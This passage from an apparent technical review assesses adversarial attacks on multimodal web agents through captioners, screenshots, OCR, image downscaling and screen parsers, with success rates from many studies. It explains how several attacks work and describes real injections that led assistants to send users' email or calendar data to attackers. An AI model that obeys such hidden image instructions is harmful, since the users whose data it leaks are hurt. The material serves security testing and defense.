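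Models often fail to detect conflicts between the text in a photo and the scene. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) placed misleading text in photos and asked two models whether the text fitted the scene. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.9% of the altered photos as conflicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2%. When asked which country a photo showed, GPT-4o-mini followed the misleading text in 56.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 37.7%.

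The closest evidence on current core models comes from Huang and colleagues, whose agents used VisualWebArena's software but faced instructions planted in ordinary page text, with no captioner involved. These attacks succeeded in 38.9% of runs against GPT-4o, 29.6% against GLM-5V-Turbo, 2.2% against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none against GPT-6.1 Sol. Each figure comes from only part of the 900 runs per model, which covered five types of attack. Still, the gap between models is wide enough that the best current ones would very likely obey far fewer misdirecting captions than GPT-4V did.

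The planted text asked for unauthorised actions, so these results are weak evidence about illusioning, where the agent keeps serving the user but relies on a false fact. Where the text appears in the input also matters. When Huang and colleagues appended the attack to the user's request, it succeeded in 32.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Training might protect an agent less if its software presents captions as trusted notes from one of its own modules rather than as page content.

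The one 2026 rerun of the captioner attack doesn't use a current core model. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on 540 tasks from VisualWebArena's shopping site, with the older open model CogVLM as the core model and BLIP-2 as the captioner. The attack succeeded in 8.9% of tasks when the agent worked from a text outline of the page and a screenshot, and in 9.3% when it worked from a numbered screenshot.

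These rates are far below those of 2024, partly because the test was different. Han and colleagues counted a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item at a point where the agent had chosen another item without the attack. A false price in the agent's answer to the user didn't count, though it would have in VWA-Adv. The agent also picked the attacker's item in 7.2% and 5.9% of decisions where the item was visible but irrelevant to the request, so the attack had little targeted effect in this set-up. The attack may have failed to change BLIP-2's captions, or the false captions may not have changed CogVLM's choice, or CogVLM may have failed to turn that choice into a valid click. Han and colleagues report only the final clicks, so we can't tell which model was responsible, and the low rates are weak evidence that a different pair of models would be safe.

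### What captions are worth

Removing the captioner prevents the captioner attack, but the core model's vision remains open to other attacks, such as the CLIP attack. In 2024, removing captions also lowered the benign success rate from 82% to 60% for GPT-4V, from 62% to 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 61% to 46% for Claude 3 Opus. Wu and colleagues found captions most useful on pages with many low-resolution pictures.

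GPT-4o lost one point, from 74% to 73%. With 200 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the test gives no evidence that captions helped GPT-4o. But they created a serious weakness, giving an attacker a 48% chance of misleading the agent about a product.

The loss for GPT-4V is probably somewhat overstated. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4V had already completed with a captioner, so they excluded any task it could complete only without one. Such tasks may be rare, but excluding them biases the comparison in favour of captions. Luck has a similar effect, since some of the captioned agent's original successes would have been flukes.

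Captions may matter even less now. The models in the OS-Omni tests worked from plain screenshots, and the best completed over two-thirds of their tasks. But this doesn't hold for every product. A core model without vision needs captions, and a small model that reads screenshots poorly may behave more like GPT-4V than GPT-4o.

### What to record

An assessor should record the share of captions the attack captures, which is the weight of the edge from the captioner to the core model. An exact-match test would miss captions that differ from the target text by a word but do the same damage.

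The share obeyed is the proportion of captured captions that lead to the attacker's goal. Testers should report it separately for illusioning and misdirection, because GPT-4o's results differed so much between the two, and should cover several wordings and user requests. They can measure it without altering any image by replacing the caption with an adversarial one in a test copy of the agent, much as Wu and colleagues did for evaluators. This shows what the agent would do if an attacker captured every caption, which is useful when the captioner's weights are unavailable or a stronger image attack may appear later.

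The last item is the benign success rate with and without captions, on the same tasks. The tasks should come from the agent's real workload, not be chosen by which configuration completes them. Each task needs several runs, because commercial models' outputs vary even on identical inputs. If the gap between the two rates is as small as GPT-4o's, the case for removing the captioner is strong even when the share obeyed is low.

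## Comparing the captioner with the core model

The evidence that a captioner is easier to attack than a core model comes mostly from one set of tests. For the ICLR paper, Wu and colleagues attacked agents built around GPT-4o in four ways:

| Attack | Where it enters | Weights the attacker needs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to a listing | Core model, as page text | None | 40% |
| Captioner attack | Separate captioner | The captioner's | 31% |
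| CLIP attack, with self-captioning | Core model, when it captions the image | None of the agent's | 19% |
| CLIP attack, without captions | Core model, as part of the screenshot | None of the agent's | 10% |

The captioner is easier to attack than the core model if the attacker can only alter an image. In that case, the captioner attack succeeded three times as often as the attack through the screenshot. This advantage disappears once the attacker can write text, because a sentence in a product description goes straight into the core model's input, and this attack worked at least as often as the one on the captioner.

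The tests behind the 31% and 10% figures also differed in several ways. The attacker had the captioner's weights but not GPT-4o's. The captioner received the photo by itself, while GPT-4o received it as a small part of a crowded page. A builder has to separate the effects of these differences to know whether captioners are inherently weak or were just more exposed in these tests.

### When the attacker can write text

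Text's nine-point lead over the captioner attack is about as large as the 95% margin of error on the difference, given 200 tasks per attack and treating the two sets of runs as independent. The captioner attack therefore isn't clearly better than text, but the evidence that text is better is weak. The 40% may be somewhat low for GPT-4o, because Wu and colleagues chose the wordings that worked best on GPT-4V. It is still striking, since every user request in the benchmark required looking at the screenshot, and a planted sentence often overrode what the model could see.

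A later comparison found a much larger advantage for text, though over the CLIP attack rather than the captioner attack. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had agents choose one of eight films or products that all fitted the user's request, so a random choice would pick the attacker's item 12.5% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the core model, the CLIP attack raised this to 18% for films and 19% for products. Rewriting the item's description raised it to 59% for films and 67% for products. The rewritten description was meant to appeal more to the model without containing false information, and the attacker refined it by observing which item the agent picked.

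The size of the lead depends on the core model. When choosing products, Pixtral Large picked the attacker's item in 17% of rounds with rewritten text and 14% with the CLIP attack. With 100 rounds each, that difference is too small to show that either attack works better. The attacker's goal was also easier than those in VWA-Adv, because the agent could choose the attacker's item and still do what the user asked.

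Jiang and colleagues tested whether image attacks, which succeed less often than text attacks, are harder to notice. They told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items had been manipulated and asked which. It identified the rewritten descriptions 18.5% of the time and the altered images 20% of the time, both not far above the 12.5% expected by chance. A seller may therefore gain little secrecy by altering the photo rather than rewriting the description, provided the rewrite avoids obvious instructions.

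The 40% figure for GPT-4o is a poor guide to current agents, because instructions planted in page text almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol in tests by Huang and colleagues. Persuasive descriptions may still work on current models, since they contain no instruction for the model to ignore, but Jiang and colleagues tested no commercial model newer than GPT-4.1.

### How the CLIP attack works

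A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained so that the embeddings of a picture and its description point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well they match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The attacker writes a false description, $y^+$, and usually a description of what the photo really shows, $y^-$, known as the negative text. They then look for the change to the photo that maximises

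$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[\cos\left(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\,E_y^{(i)}(y^+)\right)-\cos\left(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\,E_y^{(i)}(y^-)\right)\right]$$

within the usual limit of 16/256. For each CLIP model, numbered $i$, $E_x^{(i)}$ produces the embedding of the photo and $E_y^{(i)}$ that of a description. The first cosine rewards a photo that matches the false description, and the second penalises one that still matches the true description. Adding up the scores of four models favours changes that fool all of them, which are more likely to fool a fifth model that the attacker can't inspect.

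Wu and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. They asked GPT-4V to describe the altered photos and counted how often its description matched the false one:

| Version of the attack | Matching descriptions |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 71% |
| Without the negative text | 46% |
| With a single CLIP model | 9%, 20%, 23% or 31%, depending on the model |

The 71% figure covers only claims about visible things, such as objects and colours. The figure across all the target texts was 58%. That is still a large effect on a model whose image encoder nobody outside OpenAI could examine, and most of the effect depended on using several CLIP models together.

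Wu and colleagues shrank each photo to 180 pixels before calculating the change, and found that the attack worked less well with larger versions. Their explanation is that a change calculated on a larger image can more easily rely on quirks of the four CLIP models that other models don't share. The resolution at which GPT-4V later received the photo made little difference, so resizing uploads is unlikely to stop the attack.

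Wu and colleagues also used feedback from models to choose each attack image. They saved several versions of each photo, had vision-language models describe them, and used GPT-4 to pick the version with the most successful description. A tester who skips this selection may get a lower attack success rate and mistake it for robustness.

### Why the attack seldom worked through a screenshot

An altered photo that leads a model to a false description when shown alone may not do so when it is one of twenty on a page. Wu and colleagues isolated two possible reasons in a synthetic test. They placed four pictures on a blank background, with the first one altered, and asked the model to select the first picture that matched the false description. They varied the size of the pictures and of the whole screenshot, and included or left out text about the original picture.

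| Picture size / screenshot size, in pixels | Success without other text | Success with other text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, success rose steadily as the picture took up more of the screenshot. Adding text about the original picture lowered success in every row, by 7 to 23 points. With this text, a 256-pixel picture in a large screenshot overtook a 128-pixel picture in a small one, despite filling a smaller share of the screenshot. The number of pixels in the picture seems to matter as well as its share of the screenshot, perhaps because more detail helps the picture outweigh the text.

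A shop page, with small photos and a product title beside each one, resembles the conditions in this table that are least favourable to the attacker. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be easier to attack because they have less text and relatively larger images. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than as success rates, since a model choosing at random among the four pictures would be right a quarter of the time.

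Image size affects the success rate even when the attacker has the core model's weights. Han and colleagues built pages with four equally large images and calculated a separate attack for each image size. Averaged over five open models, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases when the altered image filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Even at 2%, this attack did far better than the CLIP attack did on GPT-4o. Differences in models and tasks explain some of that gap, but access to the weights probably explains much of it.

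The CLIP attack can also convey less, because it makes a photo resemble a description, whereas a captioner can produce several sentences of instructions. In the June 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues reported the CLIP attack only for illusioning, where it succeeded in 18% of GPT-4o's tasks without captions and 34% with self-captioning. If about 55% of the ICLR tasks were illusioning, as the captioner results suggest, and the attack never achieved misdirection, the overall rates would be 10% and 19%, exactly as published. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but it suggests that part of the captioner's apparent weakness comes from counting goals that the CLIP attack could hardly pursue.

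### What changes when the core model writes the captions

Self-captioning removes the separate captioner but keeps the captions. The core model receives each image by itself, describes it, and later receives the description along with the screenshot. Wu and colleagues tested illusioning attacks on all three designs in June 2024:

| Core model | Captioner attack, separate captioner | Captioner attack, self-captioning | CLIP attack, self-captioning | CLIP attack, no captions |
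|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 6% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 34% | 18% |

The captioner attack nearly stopped working when GPT-4V described the photos, because the pixel changes were tailored to LLaVA's weights. GPT-4V described almost all of the photos correctly, so the false caption rarely entered the agent's input.

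Self-captioning made the CLIP attack more successful because the core model receives the altered photo alone, without the rest of the screenshot or a product title to contradict it. If the model misdescribes the photo, the mistake enters its input as plain text, which these models tended to treat as accurate.

Some of the increase also came from the agents becoming more capable. GPT-4V's benign success rate rose from 60% without captions to 77% with its own captions, and an agent that completes more tasks can also complete more of the attacker's. A proportional rise would have taken the ASR from 21% to about 27%, but the actual figure was 43%. For Claude 3 Opus, the same calculation gives 24%, so higher capability could account for most of the rise to 26%. Higher capability can't explain the result for GPT-4o, whose benign success rate only rose from 73% to 74% while the ASR nearly doubled.

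These figures also show roughly how much each advantage helped the attacker. For GPT-4o, illusioning success fell by similar amounts at each step, from 48% to 34% when the attacker lacked the captioner's weights and from 34% to 18% when there were no captions. For GPT-4V, it fell by 32 points without the weights and another 22 without captions.

In the ICLR tests, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions were adversarial, compared with 92% of LLaVA's. But GPT-4o apparently acted on about half of its own false captions (19% out of 38%) and only a third of LLaVA's. One likely reason is that many of LLaVA's captions contained instructions, which GPT-4o tended to resist. Another is that the CLIP attack also alters the core model's perception, so the screenshot may support the false caption instead of contradicting it. A lower rate of adversarial captions can therefore overstate how much safer an agent has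 become.

### Transfer attacks on newer models

The CLIP attack from 2024 does badly in recent comparisons, but some newer transfer attacks do very well. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to make four commercial models output a sentence of the attacker's choice. One task was to describe an image and the other was to answer a science question about one, with 100 images for each. All the attacks had a pixel limit of 16. On the questions, the rates were:

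| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 49% | 11% | 39% | 0% |
| FOA-Attack | 53% | 12% | 42% | 0% |
| CoTTA (the new attack) | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |

In the captioning task, the CLIP attack had a success rate of up to 10% under a looser criterion, which accepted a description of an image containing the sentence in place of the sentence itself.

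CoTTA combines very faint text with other pixel changes, all within the same limit. It makes the photo's embedding match two targets, the attacker's sentence and a picture of that sentence. Removing the picture target cut success on GPT-4o from 81% to 27% under the looser criterion, while removing the text target only cut it to 75%. The older CLIP attack has only a text target, which probably explains much of its poor performance.

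Despite these results, the CLIP attack may still work for its original purpose, which was to make a black cellphone look white rather than to make a model recite a sentence. Jiang and colleagues also used text targets, with a larger collection of CLIP models and half the pixel limit, and their altered pictures changed what GPT-4o perceived 65.8% of the time. The effect on an agent's choices was smaller. They report changing what GPT-4.1 perceived more than half the time, but altering only the image raised the share of rounds in which the agent chose the item from 11.8% to 18.8%.

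*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on current models. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, makes one photo resemble another photo instead of a description. Earlier attacks of this kind compared a random crop of each photo at every step, and the researchers found that the best direction for changing the pixels varied almost completely from crop to crop. M-Attack-V2 averages over ten crops per step and adds two pictures similar to the target, so that the steps work against one another less.

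On 100 pairs of photos, with a pixel limit of 16, the attack got GPT-6 Astra to describe the target photo in 60% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. The best earlier attack reached 45% on the two GPT models. Adding two more open models to the calculation raised the rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. Reasoning may not offer much protection, since the attack succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which sometimes detected odd visual artefacts but still described the false content.

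The two studies tested the older M-Attack with different targets, so their results do not show that Claude became easier to fool between versions 4.5 and 5.5. M-Attack's success rate was 6% or less on Claude 4.5, where the target was a chosen sentence, and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, where it was a description of a natural scene. The choice of target makes a large difference even for a single model. According to Ding and colleagues, M-Attack exceeded 90% on GPT-4o in its original tests with natural scenes, but they measured 32% to 49% with sentences.

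Neither study involved an agent. The models received a whole image, as in self-captioning, so the results apply more to that design than to one that works from screenshots. For a self-captioning agent, the share of captured captions could now be well above the 38% that Wu and colleagues measured. But an attacker who needs a precise false detail would probably succeed less often than the headline rates. When Zhao and colleagues counted only descriptions that matched all the target photo's keywords, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

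### When the attacker has the core model's weights

The tests with GPT-4o couldn't measure how well a core model resists an attacker who has its weights. Han and colleagues tested this with the open model CogVLM. Their attack, WebMirage, targets the core model through the screenshot. It succeeded 96% of the time on the shopping tasks where the captioner attack succeeded about 9% of the time. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 16/255 and white-box access to the model they targeted.

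WebMirage calculates the pixel changes over many versions of a page, with the altered photo in different positions and beside different products. Each version numbers its elements differently, so WebMirage trains the changes to make the core model output whichever number belongs to the attacker's item. It targets only the words that the agent's software turns into a click, leaving out the core model's reasoning, which reduces the target from more than 100 tokens to about 8.

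Set beside the earlier results, this reverses the ranking:

| Agent and attacker's access | Through captions | Through the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no weights | 19% | 10% |
| CogVLM with BLIP-2, weights of the attacked model | 9% | 96% |

The second row is less conclusive than it looks because Han and colleagues designed WebMirage for the outcome they measured, a click on the attacker's item, but adapted the captioner attack from other work. They also ran this comparison on page layouts used in the calculation. On public websites, unfamiliar layouts reduced WebMirage's success by only 2 to 8 points, so familiar layouts alone can't explain the gap.

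The attack's design mattered as much as the component it targeted. Chameleon, another white-box attack on the core model, succeeded in 17% to 18% of the same tasks. It targeted one fixed element number, which becomes wrong when the page changes. A version of WebMirage that targeted the core model's full response reached 71% to 73%. Success rates for attacks on the core model ranged from 17% to 96% depending on their design, so the captioner attack's 9% may also reflect a poor fit to the test.

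Still, the results show that core models are not always harder to attack than captioners. An open core model gives attackers the same access that made captioners vulnerable. Keeping the exact version secret offers limited protection, because attacks calculated on one model succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as upgraded or fine-tuned versions. Across unrelated model families, the rate fell to 4.5% to 24%.

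### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives the attacker equal access to the captioner and the core model. If both models are open, the tester can attack each one with access to its weights, then repeat both attacks without that access. The tester should send the altered photo only to the component under attack and a clean copy to the other. Otherwise the altered photo may affect the agent through both components, as it can with self-captioning.

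The pixel limit also has to be the same. When Han and colleagues lowered the limit from 16/255 to 8/255 on retail sites, average attack success fell from 93.8% to 73.2%. A 20-point difference between two components could therefore come entirely from different limits. The attacks should also get similar computing time and the same number of chances to query the agent and pick the best version of the photo.

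The comparison should use the same tasks, starting pages and success criteria for both attacks. False claims about visible features, such as a product's colour, are the best common test because either attack can target them. Instructions and hidden facts, such as a seller's email address, belong in a separate comparison because an attack may fail on them only because it can't express the goal. The score should count false answers to the user as well as wrong clicks.

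Detecting a smaller difference takes more tasks. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 31% and 40%, a test needs about 440 independent tasks for each attack, more than twice as many as VWA-Adv contains. Running both attacks on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can reduce that number. If the core model is commercial, nobody outside the company that owns it can run the white-box half of the test, and the tester should record that result as unknown instead of counting it in the core model's favour.

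## Testing text extraction and screen parsing

Text extractors and screen parsers, like captioners, turn part of an image into words for the core model. Text extraction (OCR) is meant to copy the words in an image exactly, so an attacker can get a sentence to the core model by writing it in the image, without the pixel calculations that a captioner attack requires.

A text extractor may copy text that the user can't see, or small pixel changes may make it misread visible text. A screen parser may give a button the wrong label or position. Security researchers have hijacked real products with hidden text, but there is much less evidence that pixel attacks can hijack a whole agent through OCR than through a captioner. Most studies of pixel attacks on OCR show only that the transcription is wrong and don't test what an agent would do with it.

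### Text that people overlook

In October 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet users can ask the assistant about a screenshot of a web page. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes how Brave hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on yellow. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, the assistant treated the hidden text as commands. According to a commentary of the same title by the software developer Simon Willison, the assistant in the demonstration followed instructions to find the user's email address in their account settings and send it to an outside website.

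The extraction step worked correctly here, since the words were in the picture. The failure came afterwards, when Comet passed the text to its language model without separating it from the user's question. This is especially risky because current core models follow instructions in the user's question far more often than instructions in page text, as Huang and colleagues found.

Chaikin and Sahib of Brave write that the recognition happened "possibly via OCR though we can't tell for sure", because Comet isn't open source. A vision-language model may have read the words straight from the screenshot, without a separate OCR module. Brave is also a competitor that was developing its own browsing agent, as Chaikin and Sahib had explained in *Agentic Browser Security*. The demonstration is specific enough for others to check, but it is a single case and gives no success rate.

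Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no reply. On 22 October, Perplexity published a general post that called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The article also quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed a vulnerability, but that was a different one, which Brave had disclosed in August. Willison couldn't tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had mitigated the screenshot attack.

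An attacker can also hide text by making it small, but below some size models can no longer read it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images of text and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. With letters 6 pixels high, GPT-4o complied with 0.3% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1.2%. Compliance rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. Halving the contrast of larger text changed each model's rate by at most about three percentage points. People can still easily read black text on white at half contrast, so this doesn't show how faint text can get before models miss it. But the results suggest that testers should try pale text as well as tiny text, and in several sizes.

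### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Some hidden text is unreadable in the original picture and appears only when software resizes the picture for a model. If a program shrinks a photo from 2,000 pixels wide to 500 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, the small picture depends on only one in sixteen of the original pixels. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the whole small picture, while a person looking at the full-size photo mostly sees the rest. More sophisticated methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can exploit them in a similar way.

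In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits used this effect to attack several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark agent. In the most serious case, a user gave a harmless-looking image to the Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

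That result also depended on a permission setting. Trail of Bits had connected the assistant to the automation service Zapier with a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user. The command line also showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the image, but at full size, so the user saw something different from what the model received.

The attacker has to know how the product shrinks images. Software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, so Trail of Bits sent test patterns to each system to identify its method before making the attack image. The firm recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images, or at least showing users the version that the model receives. It advises against looking for the safest resizing method, because attacks aren't restricted to the common ones.

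Trail of Bits reported demonstrations rather than success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tested an attack that adjusts the image after each response from the model. (Han and colleagues ran a different attack, also called Chameleon, against CogVLM.) It succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks that used a fixed image. A failed test with one prepared image is therefore weak evidence that a system resists this kind of attack.

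Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, trained an image generator to blend writing into busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth, then made 300 images 512 pixels wide. An attack counted as successful if a model reported the text in the shrunken image but not in the full-size one. They didn't test whether people could see the text. The average success rate across four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, was 58.75% when the images were shrunk to 64 pixels. It fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336.

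This attack therefore mainly threatens agents that shrink images to tiny thumbnails. The low rate at 336 pixels doesn't apply to Trail of Bits' method, which tailors the image to one product's resizing software.

The same study found that an agent often read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao, Ji and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% with baseline images. It took a relevant harmful action in 4.00% of cases, up from 2.33%. If each rate covers the benchmark's 300 cases, the increase is from 7 runs to 12, which could easily be chance. The result for GPT-4o was similar, at 3.67% against 1.67%.

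Ordinary image clean-up, such as JPEG compression and blurring, left the attack's success between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% for untreated images. Zhao, Ji and colleagues did better with ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine shrunken versions and rejects the image if new text consistently appears in them. ScaleGuard cut success from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker retrained for one round against the check, ScaleGuard still cut success from 42.5% to 15.0%.

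ScaleGuard rejected none of 110 clean images, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. If each page had twenty photos, that could mean a false alarm on every second page. The check also needs ten views of every image, and the study doesn't report how long this takes.

### Small changes that alter a transcription

Attacks that make OCR misread visible text are older than multimodal agents. In 2018, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov altered images of text to fool an OCR system. Like the captioner attack, their method used gradients, so it required access to the recognition model.

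Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to do without that access. Their target was DeepSeek-OCR, a generative model that converts a picture of a page into text. The attacker can submit images and receive text, but gets no probabilities or confidence scores. To tell whether a pixel change has helped, the attack compares two transcriptions:

$$\rho(a,b)=\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

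Here $M$ is the number of characters in the matching stretches of the strings $a$ and $b$, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths. The score ranges from 0 for strings with nothing in common to 1 for identical strings. An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcription tries to lower its similarity to the original, while one who wants particular text tries to minimise $1-\rho$ between the transcription and that text.

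The similarity score measures how much of the text changed, not how much harm the change could do. "Price 40" and "Price 90" match in seven of eight characters, so they score 0.875, even though the difference could decide which product an agent buys.

Testing every pixel value separately would take far too many queries. For a photo with 750,000 values, trying each one slightly higher and slightly lower would take 1.5 million queries for a single step. Sun and colleagues instead change all the values at once in $q$ random patterns, $u_1$ to $u_q$. They add each pattern to the image, subtract it, and compare the two results:

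$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x'+hu_i)-L(x'-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

Here $x'$ is the current image, $h$ sets the strength of the pattern, and $L$ is the score the attacker wants to lower. If adding a pattern gives a higher score than subtracting it, the attack moves the image away from that pattern. The average, $\hat g$, roughly estimates the gradient. Each step uses $2q$ queries for the comparisons and one more to check the new image, regardless of image size. With four patterns, 20 steps and one initial query, the total is at most 181 queries per page.

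The pilot experiment caused severe errors but gave the attacker no control over the text. On one demonstration page, the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated a passage and leaked parts of its prompt. On another, it shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151, but the phrase the attacker wanted never appeared. In the formal tests, Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if similarity to the original fell to 0.05 or below. None of the nine completed pages met this threshold, and the attempts to insert chosen text into Chinese pages didn't change the output.

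These results don't show that DeepSeek-OCR is robust. Zero successes in nine is compatible with a true success rate of more than 25%, and the threshold is so strict that even the page that ended in a repetition loop, at 0.0571, would have missed it. A page with every price wrong could miss it by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues also hadn't yet measured how much the output varies between identical queries, so the attack might not have caused some of the smaller changes. Because DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, an attacker who knows that an agent uses it could calculate gradients directly, as in the captioner attack. The study didn't test how well that would work.

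*AIRRI* (2026), a paper on making text that people can read but machines can't, compared three OCR systems by character error rate. This is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. On one set of documents, an attack called Rays produced an error rate of 25.72% on GOT-OCR, a vision-language model built for reading documents, and 11.44% on the more conventional EasyOCR.

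Some of the errors may come from the test rather than the attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, GOT-OCR had an error rate of nearly 20% on isolated lines of text, compared with about 4% to 6% for EasyOCR and Tesseract. *AIRRI* attributes this to GOT-OCR's training on full pages, which seems to make it less accurate on lines without their context. A tester therefore needs to measure the error rate on clean crops as well as on attacked ones.

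A vision-language model used as an extractor may also change text without an attack. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests for this by altering about 5% of the characters in ordinary passages, turning the passages into page images, and checking whether models copy the odd spellings or silently correct them. An assessor could do the same with product codes, prices and email addresses, where a plausible correction can do as much damage as an attack.

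A small controlled error is usually worse for an agent than a garbled page, because a false price or address can make the agent finish the wrong task, while garbled text may stop it from finishing. So far, the published pixel attacks on generative OCR have shown garbling more clearly than controlled errors.

### Parsers that find and label buttons

A screen parser does more than extract text. OmniParser, an open-source parser from Microsoft, uses one model to find icons and other clickable elements, an OCR module to read the text, and a small captioner to describe what each icon does. It combines the results into numbered boxes on the screenshot and a list of their contents and positions.

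The icon describer is a captioner, so an attack on captioners might work on it. The detector adds a different risk, because the agent's software may use the parser's box to work out where to click when the core model answers "click 30". If the box is in the wrong place, the agent will click the wrong thing even when the core model makes the right choice. The map of such an agent needs two arrows from the parser, one to the core model and one to the module that carries out the click.

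There is little direct evidence on attacks against text extraction and screen parsing. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied a Windows agent that used the screen parser OmniParser, but they attacked the agent's core model, Llama 3.2 Vision, with access to its weights. They altered about a seventh of the screen, in a desktop background or a social media post, to make the model write a short program that would either overfill the computer's memory or open an explicit website.

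This attack worked only if the parser's output stayed the same, because new boxes over the altered area would have disturbed it. Aichberger and colleagues regularly checked for new boxes and prepared a procedure to undo any change that caused one, but they never had to use it. OmniParser therefore tolerated pixel changes designed for another model, but nobody in this study was trying to fool OmniParser.

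They then replaced OmniParser with a parser that combined the object detector GroundingDINO with Tesseract, without recalculating the attack. The table gives success rates on user requests and screens that they hadn't used to calculate the attack. The first figure in each pair is for a core model that always outputs the most likely next token, and the second is for one that samples tokens according to their probabilities.

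| Where the altered image was | Attacker's goal | OmniParser | Replacement parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop background | Overfill memory | 100% / 89% | 59% / 36% |
| Desktop background | Open website | 100% / 90% | 40% / 24% |
| Social media post | Overfill memory | 100% / 75% | 62% / 29% |
| Social media post | Open website | 100% / 84% | 98% / 71% |

The attack transfers to a new parser, as Aichberger and colleagues conclude, but the swap cut success by more than a third in three of the four cases. The parser's boxes and descriptions form part of the core model's input, so changing them can weaken an attack tuned to the old ones. The last row shows why a builder shouldn't rely on changing parsers as a defense. Aichberger and colleagues also expect that attackers would do better if they included several parsers when calculating the attack.

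An assessor can test for misplaced or mislabelled elements by borrowing a design from work on documents. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts with the text and boxes that OCR produces, then moves only the boxes, changes only the words, or does both. Applied to a screen parser's output, these tests would show whether an agent's failures come from false labels or false positions. They wouldn't show how easily an attacker could cause either error by altering an image.

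### Whether extraction makes injected text more dangerous

If a core model resists instructions in an image but obeys the same words as plain text, an OCR module could make an attack more effective by extracting the words as text. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared how models respond to harmful requests in each form. The middle column below gives the share of requests each model complied with as plain text, and the last column gives its highest compliance rate for any size of text in an image.

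| Model | Plain text | Text in an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Plain text was nearly five times as effective on GPT-4o and about twice as effective on Claude. The difference was small on Mistral and negligible on Qwen.

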